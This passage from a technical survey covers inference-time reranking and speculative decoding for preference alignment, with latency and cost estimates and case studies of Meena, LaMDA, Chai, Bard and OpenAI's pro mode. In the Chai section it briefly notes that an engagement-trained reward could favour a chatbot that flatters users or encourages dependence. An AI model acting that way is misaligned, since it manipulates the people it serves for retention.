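Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each reply as a box that costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. This is Pandora's box, a classic problem in economics. If the distribution of rewards v is known and each reply costs k, the best rule is to keep generating until a reward reaches the threshold τ at which

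average of max(v − τ, 0) = k

At the threshold τ, the average gain from one more reply equals the penalty for generating it. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and the penalty is 0.05 per reply, then τ = ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, and on average one reply in 20 reaches it.

In practice, the server has to estimate the reward distribution from the replies generated so far. Kalayci and colleagues therefore stop only when the best reward exceeds an optimistic estimate of the threshold, which reduces the risk of stopping too soon. Because reward scales differ between prompts, they measure each reward against the estimated top 1 per cent of replies to the same prompt. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer replies on average.

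The main experiments generate replies one after another, which saves compute but is very slow. The table shows the decoding time for the example in which one reply in 20 is good enough, with 500-token replies at 15 milliseconds per token. It assumes that a larger batch doesn't slow the machine.

| Replies per round | Average number generated | Average decoding time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
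| 1 | 20 | 150 s | 11 min |
| 16 | 29 | 13 s | 45 s |
| 64 | 67 | 7.8 s | 15 s |

Generating 16 replies at a time produces 43 per cent more replies than generating them one by one, but is 11 times faster on average. With 64 at a time, most requests need only one round, and the method is close to ordinary best-of-64. For an interactive product, then, these rules are mainly useful for deciding whether a second round is worthwhile, which is how Jacobson and colleagues use them. None of them makes the wait shorter than the time needed to generate one complete reply.

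### Good replies that start badly

The main risk of early stopping is discarding a reply that would have improved. For example, a reply that opens by describing how hackers begin could go on to give instructions for a theft or advice on protecting an account. A reward model that scores only the first sentence can't distinguish between the two.

If speculative rejection occasionally discards the best candidate, the loss is small in a large pool. On average, the best of 3,600 random replies beats about 99.97 per cent of all possible replies, and the second best beats 99.94 per cent. With 16 candidates the figures are 94 and 88 per cent, and with four they are 80 and 60 per cent. Such mistakes therefore matter more in the small pools that suit a live service.

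A large pool of candidates doesn't help if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. If it gives low scores to replies that open with a clarifying question or a caveat, the server may discard all of them, including those that would have ended well.

Replies that finish early may also have an unfair advantage, because when the server makes a cut, it compares their final scores with the partial scores of the others. In the bank example, the good reply's score rose from 2.92 to 8.19 as it grew, so a mediocre reply that had already finished with a score of 5 would have ranked above it at the cut. The win rates are consistent with this. Speculative rejection's average win rate rose from 66.2 to 70.0 per cent after a correction for length, which suggests that its replies were shorter than those of best-of-120. The correction made almost no difference for best-of-3,840.

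Sun and colleagues suggest training the reward model as a value function, which would make the scores of complete and incomplete replies comparable. The rest of the algorithm could stay the same. Methods for this kind of training already exist, including those in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* and the work of Mudgal and colleagues. Sun and colleagues say the change would make the speedup optimal, but they don't prove or test this in their paper.

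A value function would also have limits. Those that Mudgal and colleagues trained agreed with people's choices less often than their reward model did, at least on complete replies. A value function that predicts the average score also doesn't show how much the score could vary. Suppose one opening leads to a final reward of 5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another to 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The first opening is better if the server keeps only one candidate. But if it keeps many and needs one of them to exceed 6, the second is better, because each of its candidates has a 23 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 2 per cent for the first.

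Sun and colleagues also propose varying the rejection rate by prompt, because partial scores are probably more reliable for some prompts than for others. The server would need to identify those prompts before the candidates were complete, a problem they leave to future research.

### Tests in serving engines

No test of early-stopped best-of-N with a reward model in vLLM, SGLang or a similar engine seems to have been published by October 2026. The timings for speculative rejection and ST-BoN come from research code, and Jacobson and colleagues' timings come from simulations.

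The nearest work covers reasoning and search. SpecScale drops weak branches on a live server during beam search for mathematics problems. Jacobson and colleagues describe Dynasor, which runs on SGLang and stops several reasoning methods once a measure of progress passes a fixed threshold. Dynasor uses the load to schedule requests, but not to determine when to stop.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) measured early stopping in vLLM on one H100, with Qwen3-8B and 16 concurrent requests. The method stops a single chain of reasoning once a provisional answer seems good enough, so the results don't apply to choosing among candidates, but the experimental design could. Requests for all the stopping rules were mixed into one queue to test them under the same conditions, and the experiment was repeated on a second GPU. Each request was timed from when the server began processing it until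 the final answer. A test of best-of-N for interactive use would also have to include time in the queue and record when the first word became visible.

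## Can a small draft model pay for the guidance?

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a small one to draft tokens ahead of it. The standard form doesn't change the large model's output distribution, so it could offset some of the time that guidance adds. Several newer methods build the reward into the drafting, but they no longer guarantee that exact distribution.

### Drafting and checking

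Leviathan and colleagues and Charlie Chen and colleagues described the standard method in 2023. In each round:

1. The draft model writes g tokens, one after another.
2. The large model reads all of them in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position.
3. From left to right, the server accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's.
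4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to add up to one. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from the large model.

Suppose the large model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the draft model gives them 40, 50 and 10 per cent. The server always accepts the first and third tokens when the draft model proposes them, and accepts the second token 60 per cent of the time. The second token therefore appears 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the time. In another 20 per cent of drafts, the server rejects the second token and replaces it with the first, which raises the first token's share from 40 to 60 per cent, so the final probabilities match the large model's exactly.

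In this example the acceptance rate a is 80 per cent. If every drafted token has the same chance of acceptance, a round yields at least two tokens with probability a, at least three with probability a², and so on. The average number of tokens per pass of the large model is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this gives 3.36.

Checking a draft takes little extra time because the large model has to fetch its weights for the pass anyway. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter model on an Apple laptop took 1.6 times as long for a pass over eight tokens as for a pass over one. The table applies that figure to drafts of seven tokens and assumes that each draft step takes a tenth as long as an ordinary step of the large model. A round of drafting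 and checking then takes as long as 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3 ordinary steps.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per round | Speed relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 2.5× |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.8× |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.1× |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.7× |

In practice, rounding errors can make the output of speculative decoding differ slightly from the large model's. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report an average score of 64.6 per cent for standard speculative decoding on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 65.3 for the large model alone. They attribute the difference to floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors can also change the output in ordinary serving. Verma found that changing only the software that computes attention altered the text for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

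### Speeding up guidance without changing its result

Aligning the draft model doesn't align the output of standard speculative decoding, because the check removes any preference that the large model doesn't share. Drafted tokens are only rejected more often. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that, with OPT-6.7B as the large model, aligning the 125-million-parameter draft model cut the acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08. With four drafted tokens, the formula gives 1.5 tokens per pass before alignment and 1.1 after.

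The standard method can still speed up best-of-N without changing the distribution the chosen response comes from. In the earlier example, doubling the decoding speed would cut the wait for best-of-16's first word from 13.5 seconds to 7.7, but the user would still see nothing until all 16 responses were finished.

Speculative decoding can also speed up token-level guidance, because its acceptance rule works with any probabilities the server can compute, including guided ones. By the earlier estimates for an A100, an eight-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter guide takes at least 9.5 milliseconds per step. Drafting four tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would add about 4 milliseconds, for a total of 13.5. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, each step yields an average of 3.36 tokens, so each token takes about 4 milliseconds, half the time of unguided decoding without a draft.

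The draft model therefore saves enough time to offset what guidance adds, as long as the acceptance rate stays above about 0.42. Strong guidance makes that rate harder to maintain because it moves the target distribution away from that of an ordinary draft model.

### Reward-shifted sampling: drafting with an aligned model

Li and colleagues keep the aligned draft model but change the check. The server accepts a drafted token with probability

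min(1, large model's probability / *unaligned* draft model's probability)

The acceptance check here divides the large model's probability for a token by the probability from the draft model as it was before preference training. A token therefore no longer fails the check just because its reward led the aligned draft to give it a high probability. After a rejection, the server samples a replacement in proportion to the aligned draft's probability times (large / unaligned draft − 1), with negative values set to zero. No separate reward model runs during decoding.

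Li and colleagues present a proof that the output follows the standard alignment target, the large model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β). The proof assumes that preference training has shifted the draft model by exactly the same factor, which they acknowledge is hard to verify.

The proof also leaves out the constants that make each distribution add up to one. These cancel only if exp(r/β) has the same average under both models. Suppose the reward triples the weight of a helpful word relative to a curt one. The unaligned draft model chooses the helpful word 20 per cent of the time and the large model 40 per cent. The aligned draft then chooses it 43 per cent of the time, and the target is 67 per cent. Under the new rule, the server outputs it 57 per cent of the time, well above the large model's 40 per cent but short of the target.

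Using the aligned draft for a whole reply adds a further approximation, because the draft favours tokens that lead to high rewards when the small model finishes the reply, whereas the target depends on how the large model would finish it.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so they are direct evidence about preference alignment. Replies were up to 128 tokens long, and a separate seven-billion-parameter reward model scored them.

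| Large model | Ordinary decoding | Best-of-N | Reward-shifted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (N = 10) | 6.5 s, reward 5.63 | 58.0 s, 6.37 | 10.7 s, 6.14 |
| OPT-6.7B (N = 5) | 5.5 s, 3.21 | 22.7 s, 3.28 | 7.8 s, 3.88 |
| OPT-13B (N = 5) | 9.5 s, 3.13 | 69.4 s, 3.49 | 13.6 s, 4.06 |

Li and colleagues emphasise speedups of 2.9 to 5.4 times over best-of-N. However, their best-of-10 needed 1,280 passes for 128-token replies, which means it generated the candidates one after another. On an idle machine, ten parallel candidates would take little longer than one, so best-of-10 would probably finish before reward-shifted sampling.

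Reward-shifted sampling took 42 to 65 per cent longer than ordinary decoding. The large model produced only 1.1 to 1.5 tokens per pass, too few to make up for the time spent drafting. Still, the slowest of these replies arrived at about 106 milliseconds per token, faster than people read, and the server could stream it from the start.

The rewards come from a single run and look noisy. Standard speculative decoding should get the same average reward as ordinary decoding, but it scored 2.00 instead of 3.21 with OPT-6.7B and 3.85 instead of 3.13 with OPT-13B. These differences are comparable to the gains in the table. Preference training also lowered the draft model's own reward in both OPT pairs, so it isn't clear that an aligned draft caused the gains.

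### RSD: keeping draft steps that score well

In reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), developed by Liao and colleagues, the draft model writes one reasoning step at a time, ending at a blank line. A process reward model (one trained to score partial solutions) then rates the step from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, the server keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes a new one, which the server keeps without scoring. *Arbitrage* (2025) notes that raising RSD's threshold rejects more drafts, which trades speed for quality.

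The output mixes accepted draft steps with replacements from the large model. Its distribution matches neither the large model's nor the alignment target, because the server never checks how likely the large model was to write an accepted step. Liao and colleagues prove only that the output's expected reward is at least as high as the draft model's, provided that the large model's is too.

The mixture can nonetheless beat the large model. Suppose 60 per cent of draft steps and 80 per cent of the large model's steps are good, and the reward model classifies every step correctly. The server keeps the good draft steps and replaces the rest with steps from the large model, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92 per cent of the final steps are good.

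With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter large model, RSD solved 88.0 per cent of the MATH500 mathematics problems, compared with 85.6 per cent for the large model alone. Liao and colleagues calculate that RSD used almost 4.4 times less computation. In a smaller setup, the draft model solved 48 per cent of the questions without any help, ranging from 84 per cent of the easiest to 19 per cent of the hardest.

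RSD did less well at preference alignment. Liao and colleagues ran one test, on the 805 general prompts of AlpacaEval, with an ordinary reward model in place of the process reward model. Against GPT-4 Turbo's replies, the one-billion-parameter draft model won 7.1 per cent of the time, RSD 18.9 per cent, and the eight-billion-parameter large model alone 24.5 per cent. RSD thus closed about two thirds of the gap between the small and large models, but the large model gave better replies without any guidance. The threshold had been tuned little, and the reward model hadn't been trained to score partial replies, so a better scorer might improve the result.

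### Guided speculative inference: correcting for the draft model

Geuter and colleagues also draft in steps, but they take the large model's opinion into account. The draft model writes n candidate steps, and the server gives each one an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r + (1/β) × log(large model's probability / draft model's probability)

It then picks a step at random with odds proportional to exp(β × adjusted reward). In this notation, a larger β means stronger steering. The second term corrects for sampling the candidates from the draft model instead of the large one, so with enough candidates the choice follows the large model's alignment target.

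If the chosen step has an adjusted reward below 0.5, the large model writes n new candidates and the server chooses among them by their ordinary rewards. With the paper's setting of β = 20, a step loses 0.23 points if the large model considers it 100 times less likely than the draft model does. A reward of 0.7 would drop to 0.47, and the server would reject the step. This filters out some errors but also rejects some correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

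The guarantee covers the version without rejection, one step at a time, and it needs an enormous number of candidates. To keep the KL divergence from the target below ε, the theorem requires

n ≥ ((χ² + 1) × exp(2β × largest reward) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

where χ² measures how far apart the two models are. Geuter and colleagues estimate it at 1.5 to 3.9. With β = 20, a largest reward of 1 and ε = 1, n comes to more than 10¹⁷ candidates per step. They used at most 256. The bound describes the worst case, so the method may come much closer in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

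All the tests were on mathematics and science questions. The table gives results for Qwen3, with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, a 14-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on A100 GPUs. Each time is the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps, and each accuracy is an average over five benchmarks.

| Method | Time, 4 candidates | Accuracy | Time, 16 candidates | Accuracy |
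|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 9.4 s | 56.6% | 26.4 s | 58.5% |
| RSD | 11.2 s | 60.8% | 27.8 s | 60.9% |
| Guided speculative inference | 15.0 s | 65.2% | 33.3 s | 66.9% |
| Large model only | 20.7 s | 68.9% | 45.1 s | 69.4% |

Guided speculative inference cut the large model's time by 26 to 28 per cent but lost 2.5 to 3.7 points of accuracy. RSD was faster but accepted 97 to 98 per cent of draft steps, so its accuracy stayed closer to the small model's.

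A simpler baseline, the 14-billion-parameter model generating one candidate per step with no selection, scored 67.5 per cent. Guided speculative inference scored 67.2 per cent even with 256 candidates. Drafting did better with the Qwen2.5 mathematics models, scoring 59.5 per cent with four drafted candidates, compared with 58.2 per cent for a single candidate from the large model.

To use the method for preferences, an operator would have to choose β and the threshold again, because ordinary preference scores don't lie between 0 and 1.

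### SPECS: starting with the large model

*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order: the large model writes the first candidate blocks, and the draft model takes over once a block's reward exceeds a threshold. *SPECS* scores drafted blocks with almost the same formula as guided speculative inference, combining the reward with the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

The idea came from an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the first eight steps of each solution. When the reward model rated the partial solution highly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could finish it about as successfully as the 7-billion-parameter model. When the rating was low, the smaller model almost never reached a correct answer.

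On mathematics and science questions, SPECS matched or exceeded the accuracy of beam search with up to 18 per cent less latency. Cemri and colleagues prove that its output approaches the alignment target as the number of candidates grows, but their proof assumes an ideal reward model and a randomly drawn number of candidates for each block. They don't test conversational preferences.

The order in which SPECS uses its models suits interactive use reasonably well. SPECS uses the better model for the opening, where a mistake does the most damage in blockwise selection. The faster drafts come later, but speed matters least by then because the user already has something to read.

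### What happens on a busy server

When batches are small, checking drafted tokens uses compute that would otherwise sit idle. Past the crossover batch size, no compute is idle, so each rejected token delays other users' replies.

The table shows the estimated effect for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100, using an average context of 1,000 tokens and the earlier rough constants for step time. The draft model writes four tokens per round, and each draft step takes an eighth as long as an ordinary step.

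| Sequences in the batch | Speed at a = 0.8 | Speed at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| 32 | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| 128 | 1.5× | 0.9× |
| 480 | 1.3× | 0.75× |

The last row corresponds to 30 users with 16 candidates each. Best-of-N and speculative decoding use the same spare capacity, so an operator who has already filled the batch with candidates will gain less from drafting.

Long contexts reduce the slowdown because the GPU reads a sequence's KV cache once for all its drafted tokens. With very short contexts this benefit disappears, and by the same formula a large enough batch would run about 40 per cent slower even at an acceptance rate of 0.8.

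Geuter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which EAGLE-2, a widely used drafting system, produced up to 50 per cent fewer tokens per second than the large model alone at larger batch sizes. They add that its successor, EAGLE-3, had no published tests beyond a batch size of 64 and wasn't always faster than the large model even up to that size. They therefore left standard speculative decoding out of their comparison.

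The guided speculative inference paper argues that its method avoids the problem because both models generate all their candidates in parallel. That reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. With the Qwen3 models, every drafted token passes through 22.7 billion parameters: 1.7 billion to generate it, 14 billion to check it and 7 billion to score it. Choosing among the large model's own candidates takes 21 billion per token. When the steps that the large model has to rewrite are included, guided speculative inference does roughly 20 per cent more arithmetic than the method it is meant to speed up, so its advantage would probably disappear on a fully loaded machine.

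RSD can save arithmetic because the large model runs only when a draft step fails. But to generate a replacement, the large model must also process any earlier steps it hasn't yet processed, so it skips accepted steps only if no later step fails. The saving also depends on the reward model. Liao and colleagues liken its 18 calls per question to generating 18 tokens, which is fair for latency on an idle GPU but not for arithmetic, because the reward model has to process every token of every step. If their 4.4-fold saving counts each call as one token, counting every token would lower it to about threefold. The saving would be smaller still if the calculation also leaves out the accepted steps that the large model has to process. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and two 7-billion-parameter models for generation and scoring, drafting and scoring alone take more arithmetic than running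 only the large model.

With standard speculative decoding, unlike the reward-based methods, a busy server can shorten the drafts or stop drafting, and users will notice only the change in speed. Switching off RSD would change the replies themselves, because the draft model writes most of the text.

### Memory for the extra models

The table gives the weights for setups from these papers, at two bytes per parameter.

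| Setup | Large model | Draft models | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-shifted sampling, Llama | 16 GB | 2 GB | – | 18 GB |
| SPECS, Qwen2.5 | 14 GB | 3 GB | 14 GB | 31 GB |
| RSD on AlpacaEval | 16 GB | 2 GB | 16 GB | 34 GB |
| Guided speculative inference, Qwen3 | 28 GB | 3 GB | 14 GB | 45 GB |

Reward-shifted sampling needs two small models, the aligned draft model and its version from before alignment, because the check uses probabilities from both. It still uses by far the least memory because it has no reward model.

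Each model also keeps its own KV cache unless it reprocesses the text. In the AlpacaEval setup, the three caches together need about 295 kilobytes per token, compared with 131 for the large model alone. An 80-gigabyte card would have room for about 156 replies of 1,000 tokens instead of 490.

Geuter and colleagues gave each model its own GPU. With four candidates, guided speculative inference occupied three GPUs for 15 seconds (45 GPU-seconds), whereas choosing among the large model's candidates would need two GPUs for 20.7 seconds (41 GPU-seconds). Guided speculative inference therefore shortens the user's wait but costs the operator slightly more, unless other requests use the GPUs when they would otherwise be idle.

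Liao and colleagues tried to save memory by averaging the weights of two of the models that RSD uses. Merging the reward model with the large model raised the average score slightly, from 66.1 to 66.7 per cent. Merging the small reward model with the draft model lowered it from 65.9 to 65.0 per cent.

### When the text appears

Standard speculative decoding barely affects the time to first token (TTFT), because the large model produces the first token when it finishes processing the prompt. After that, text arrives in short bursts. If an ordinary step takes 15 milliseconds and each draft step takes 1.5, drafting four tokens and checking them takes about 21 milliseconds and yields between one and five tokens. The server can show these immediately because accepted tokens are never withdrawn. Few readers would notice the bursts. Reward-shifted sampling also produces text in bursts, but they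 are shorter because it accepts fewer drafted tokens.

With RSD and guided speculative inference, the server can show a step only after accepting it, so a rejected first step delays the first word. Guided speculative inference averaged 1.21 seconds per step with Qwen3 and 16 candidates, and rejected 8.5 per cent of the drafts. Since the large model took 1.82 seconds to write and score a step, a step must have taken about 1.1 seconds when the draft was accepted and about 2.9 when it was rejected.

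If openings are rejected about as often as other steps, far more than one request in a hundred would have its first draft rejected, so an operator with a 99th-percentile limit on TTFT has to plan for the 2.9 seconds. The large model alone would have shown its first step after about 1.8 seconds, so drafting shortens the average wait but lengthens the longest ones. SPECS avoids this delay by having the large model write the first block of a reply without waiting for a draft to fail.

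The length of a step also matters more in conversation than in mathematics. These methods end a step at a blank line, but a chat reply may be a single paragraph. The server would then have to score the entire reply before sending any of it, as in best-of-N. An operator could avoid this by ending each step after a fixed number of tokens, as in blockwise selection.

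## Which products have reranked or searched before replying?

Chai, a chat app with millions of daily users, has run best-of-N on live conversations and measured whether people came back more often. Google earlier built two research chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, that sampled several replies and ranked them. OpenAI now sells slower, more reliable answers but discloses much less about how it produces them.

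### Meena and LaMDA

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that sampled 20 replies and returned the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This method is close to OpenAI's best_of option and uses no reward model. Meena's replies had at most 128 tokens, so even the longest candidate would take under two seconds to decode at 15 milliseconds per token.

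Random sampling gave Meena a variety of possible replies, and ranking them removed much of the nonsense. When the researchers asked Meena why it liked the ocean, a beam search for the most probable reply mostly produced versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The random samples mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the sea and a move to Hawaii.

Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two percentages was about 10 points higher with 20 candidates than with one. With 400 candidates, fewer replies made sense than with 20, and specificity barely improved. A model's own probability is a weak measure of quality, and selecting by it from a larger pool creates more chances to choose a bad reply.

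About a third of the test conversations contained replies that partly repeated earlier ones, so the researchers also added a simple rule that discarded such candidates. This raised the score in live conversations from 74 to 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people.

LaMDA, a later Google chatbot, had up to 137 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it ranked 16 candidates by probability and length. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, then trained the same model to rate replies as well as write them. It discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

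3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A candidate with probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.55. One with 0.85, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 4.05 and wins, although it is less likely to make sense.

Scoring takes very little compute with this design. A separate reward model has to process the conversation and every candidate, but LaMDA had already processed that text while generating the candidates, so it only had to process a few more tokens, such as the name of the quality, to produce a rating. Each new quality requires more fine-tuning, but an operator can change the weights in the formula at any time.

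LaMDA could also check its facts before replying, which added steps that had to run in order. It wrote a draft, sent queries to a search system and rewrote the draft using the results. One draft included the false claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active more than fifty years before her first solo exhibition. After two queries, the model replaced this with a sourced claim about her flower arranging, but the user would already have seen the false one if the draft had been streamed.

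### Chai's live test

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested a Chai system in which a six-billion-parameter model wrote four candidate replies and a reward model chose one. The main reward model had 124 million parameters, about 2 per cent of the chatbot's size.

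The company trained the reward model on its users' behaviour instead of paying people to compare replies. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both. Irvine and colleagues tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and another group received replies without reranking. The retention tests used at least 10,000 users per group. The table shows the changes relative to the group without reranking.

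| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 per cent of users were still active on day 30 without reranking, the best version would have raised that to about 13 per cent. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so the third version's lead over the second could be due to chance.

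Conversations were 6.9 per cent longer with eight candidates than with four, and 13.6 per cent longer with 16 than with four. Irvine and colleagues also delayed replies on purpose and found that one extra second shortened conversations by 3.0 per cent and two seconds by 6.1 per cent. On these figures, a delay of about two seconds would cancel the benefit of going from four candidates to eight. If the trend continued beyond the two seconds they tested, a delay of about four seconds would cancel the benefit of going from four to 16.

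They kept four candidates to balance quality, latency and cost. For short messages on a machine with spare capacity, cost was probably a stronger reason than latency. They don't give reply lengths, but if messages average 50 tokens with a standard deviation of 15, and each token takes 15 milliseconds, the longest of four takes about 0.98 seconds to decode and the longest of 16 about 1.15. The extra 0.17 seconds would shorten conversations by only about half a per cent, but the server would have to generate four times as much text.

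Conversation length is also an unreliable guide to retention, since the version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention. The test of added delay measured only conversation length, so the effect of delay on retention could be larger or smaller.

A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters lengthened conversations by 32.8 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for one with 124 million. The researchers estimated that ten times more training data helped more than twice as much as a reward model ten times larger. Extra training data also doesn't slow replies, which makes it useful to an operator with a tight latency limit.

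Avoiding bad replies also seemed to matter more than finding excellent ones. A reward model trained to recognise replies rated at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one trained to recognise four-star replies added only 1.2 per cent. A small pool usually contains at least one acceptable reply, which may be why four candidates were enough for a large gain.

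The paper reads like an unfinished draft, giving the margin of error for the result with 16 candidates as "X%", for example. The reward is also commercial, and a user may keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them or encourages dependence. Still, the paper provides direct evidence that reranking can keep more users than it drives away.

### Bard's change to streaming

Google's public chatbot, Bard, originally showed each reply only when it was complete. In late October 2023 Google made real-time display the default, and 9to5Google (2023) reported that text then appeared line by line after an initial wait. Google's announcement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Bard AI Bot Can Now Respond As You Type*, said the change was made "so you don't have to wait for the full response to appear". Users could switch back in the settings. 9to5Google reported that replies arrived much more quickly with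 real-time display turned off, so streaming may have shown the first words sooner but delayed the end of the reply.

Bard also offered alternative drafts of its replies, and AIPressRoom reported that users could still view them after Google added streaming. Drafts work with streaming because the server can show one reply immediately and let the user look at the others later and choose between them. None of this coverage explains how Google picked the draft that appeared first, so Bard is not evidence that a product used best-of-N with a reward model.

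### Paying for a slower answer

OpenAI sells extra computation under the name "pro", which it used to offer as separate models. It warned that some requests to one of these, GPT-5.4 pro, could take several minutes. VentureBeat relayed one user's report that an earlier one, o3-pro, took two minutes to answer "hey there".

With GPT-5.6, pro became a setting that developers can switch on for any model in the family. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes it as doing more model work before returning one final answer, and recommends the standard mode for routine or latency-sensitive work. Customers pay the ordinary rate for every token of that extra work. Under this kind of pricing, an operator could charge customers for discarded candidates.

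However, the guide doesn't establish that there are any candidates to discard. It tells developers that they needn't ask the model for several answers, which would fit parallel sampling but also a single long process of drafting and checking. WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to the models, states that GPT-5.5 Pro uses "parallel test-time compute". Even if that is right, the server could choose an answer by majority vote or merge the answers, and neither method needs a reward model.

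OpenAI documents one form of parallel work, a beta feature in which a GPT-5.6 model divides a task among several subagents and combines their results. This can shorten the wait because each subagent does a different part of the task, unlike best-of-N, where every candidate is an attempt at the whole task.

OpenAI offers a background mode for long requests. The developer's program submits the request, then checks every few seconds whether the answer is ready. This would suit best-of-N, because nobody has to watch an empty screen. The program can also stream a background reply and resume the stream if the connection drops, but OpenAI warns that the first token takes longer to arrive than in an ordinary request.

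By late 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* listed both streaming and pro mode among the features of the GPT-6 family, but it gave no figures for how long a pro request takes to show its first word. Developers can measure that delay and count the tokens they pay for, but they can't tell from those measurements how the server arrived at the answer. The papers on Meena and Chai's chatbot, by contrast, give the number of candidates and the rule for choosing among them.

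OpenAI is more open about the delays its safety checks cause. Classifiers check for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 is writing, and some replies pause mid-stream for several seconds until the check finishes. A three-second pause in a 500-token reply raises the average time per output token (TPOT) by only 6 milliseconds, so it would be hard to notice in that average. OpenAI evidently considers an occasional pause of this length acceptable in a commercial product, at least when the alternative is showing dangerous text.

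### Choosing while the model reasons

Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this helps them plan and inspect alternatives, among other things. The user is already waiting, so a server could also use that time to compare candidates.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 hidden tokens and then a 500-token answer. With 2 seconds of prefill and 15 milliseconds per token, the first visible word appears after 32 seconds. Best-of-16 on the answer alone would raise that by 36 per cent, to 43.5 seconds. Without the hidden tokens, the same reranking would raise the wait from 2 seconds to 13.5, almost sevenfold.

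The server could instead run several chains of reasoning in parallel, choose one, and stream the answer that follows from it. The table assumes spare capacity and a standard deviation of 600 tokens in chain length, and it excludes scoring.

| Method | First visible word |
|---|---|
| One chain, answer streamed | 32.0 s |
| One chain, then the best of 16 opening blocks of 32 tokens | 32.5 s |
| Four chains, choice made when three have finished | 34.7 s |
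| Four chains, choice made when all have finished | 41.3 s |
| One chain, then best-of-16 on the whole answer | 43.5 s |

Most of the extra wait for four reasoning chains comes from the slowest one. Dropping it saves 6.6 seconds but favours shorter chains, which may have skipped a useful check.

Choosing a reasoning chain by preference is harder than choosing a finished reply, because conversational reward models are trained on the text users see. A chain can be correct and still lead to a cold or rambling answer. An operator could have each chain end with a 60-token outline of the answer and score the outline instead, which would add 0.9 seconds. The outline would probably show what the answer will recommend, but not much of its tone.

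Parallel chains also hold memory longer than parallel answers do. With Llama 3 8B, four chains of 2,000 tokens need about a gigabyte of cache before the answer begins, and on a busy server they slow responses to other users.

Many requests leave much less time for choosing a response. GPT-5.6 has six levels of reasoning effort, starting at "none", and OpenAI suggests "low" for latency-sensitive work. With only 200 hidden tokens, the first word would appear after 5 seconds, or after 16.5 seconds if the whole answer were reranked first.

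### Training the choice into the model

An operator with one fixed preference can avoid the wait by training a model to imitate the output of best-of-N. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites three 2024 papers on this technique, called best-of-N distillation, by Gui and colleagues, Amini and colleagues (who call their version variational best-of-N), and Sessa and colleagues. If a reply beats a share C of the base model's replies, and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × C^(N − 1). With 16 candidates, a reply that beats 90 per cent of the base model's replies becomes 3.3 times more likely, and a median reply about 2,000 times less likely. A model that has learned these probabilities can stream a single reply, so its first word appears after 2 seconds instead of 13.5. Son and colleagues also trained a model on their blockwise method's replies, and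 it kept most of the gain. But the preference is fixed in the weights, so a user who wants blunter replies needs another model or some steering during decoding.

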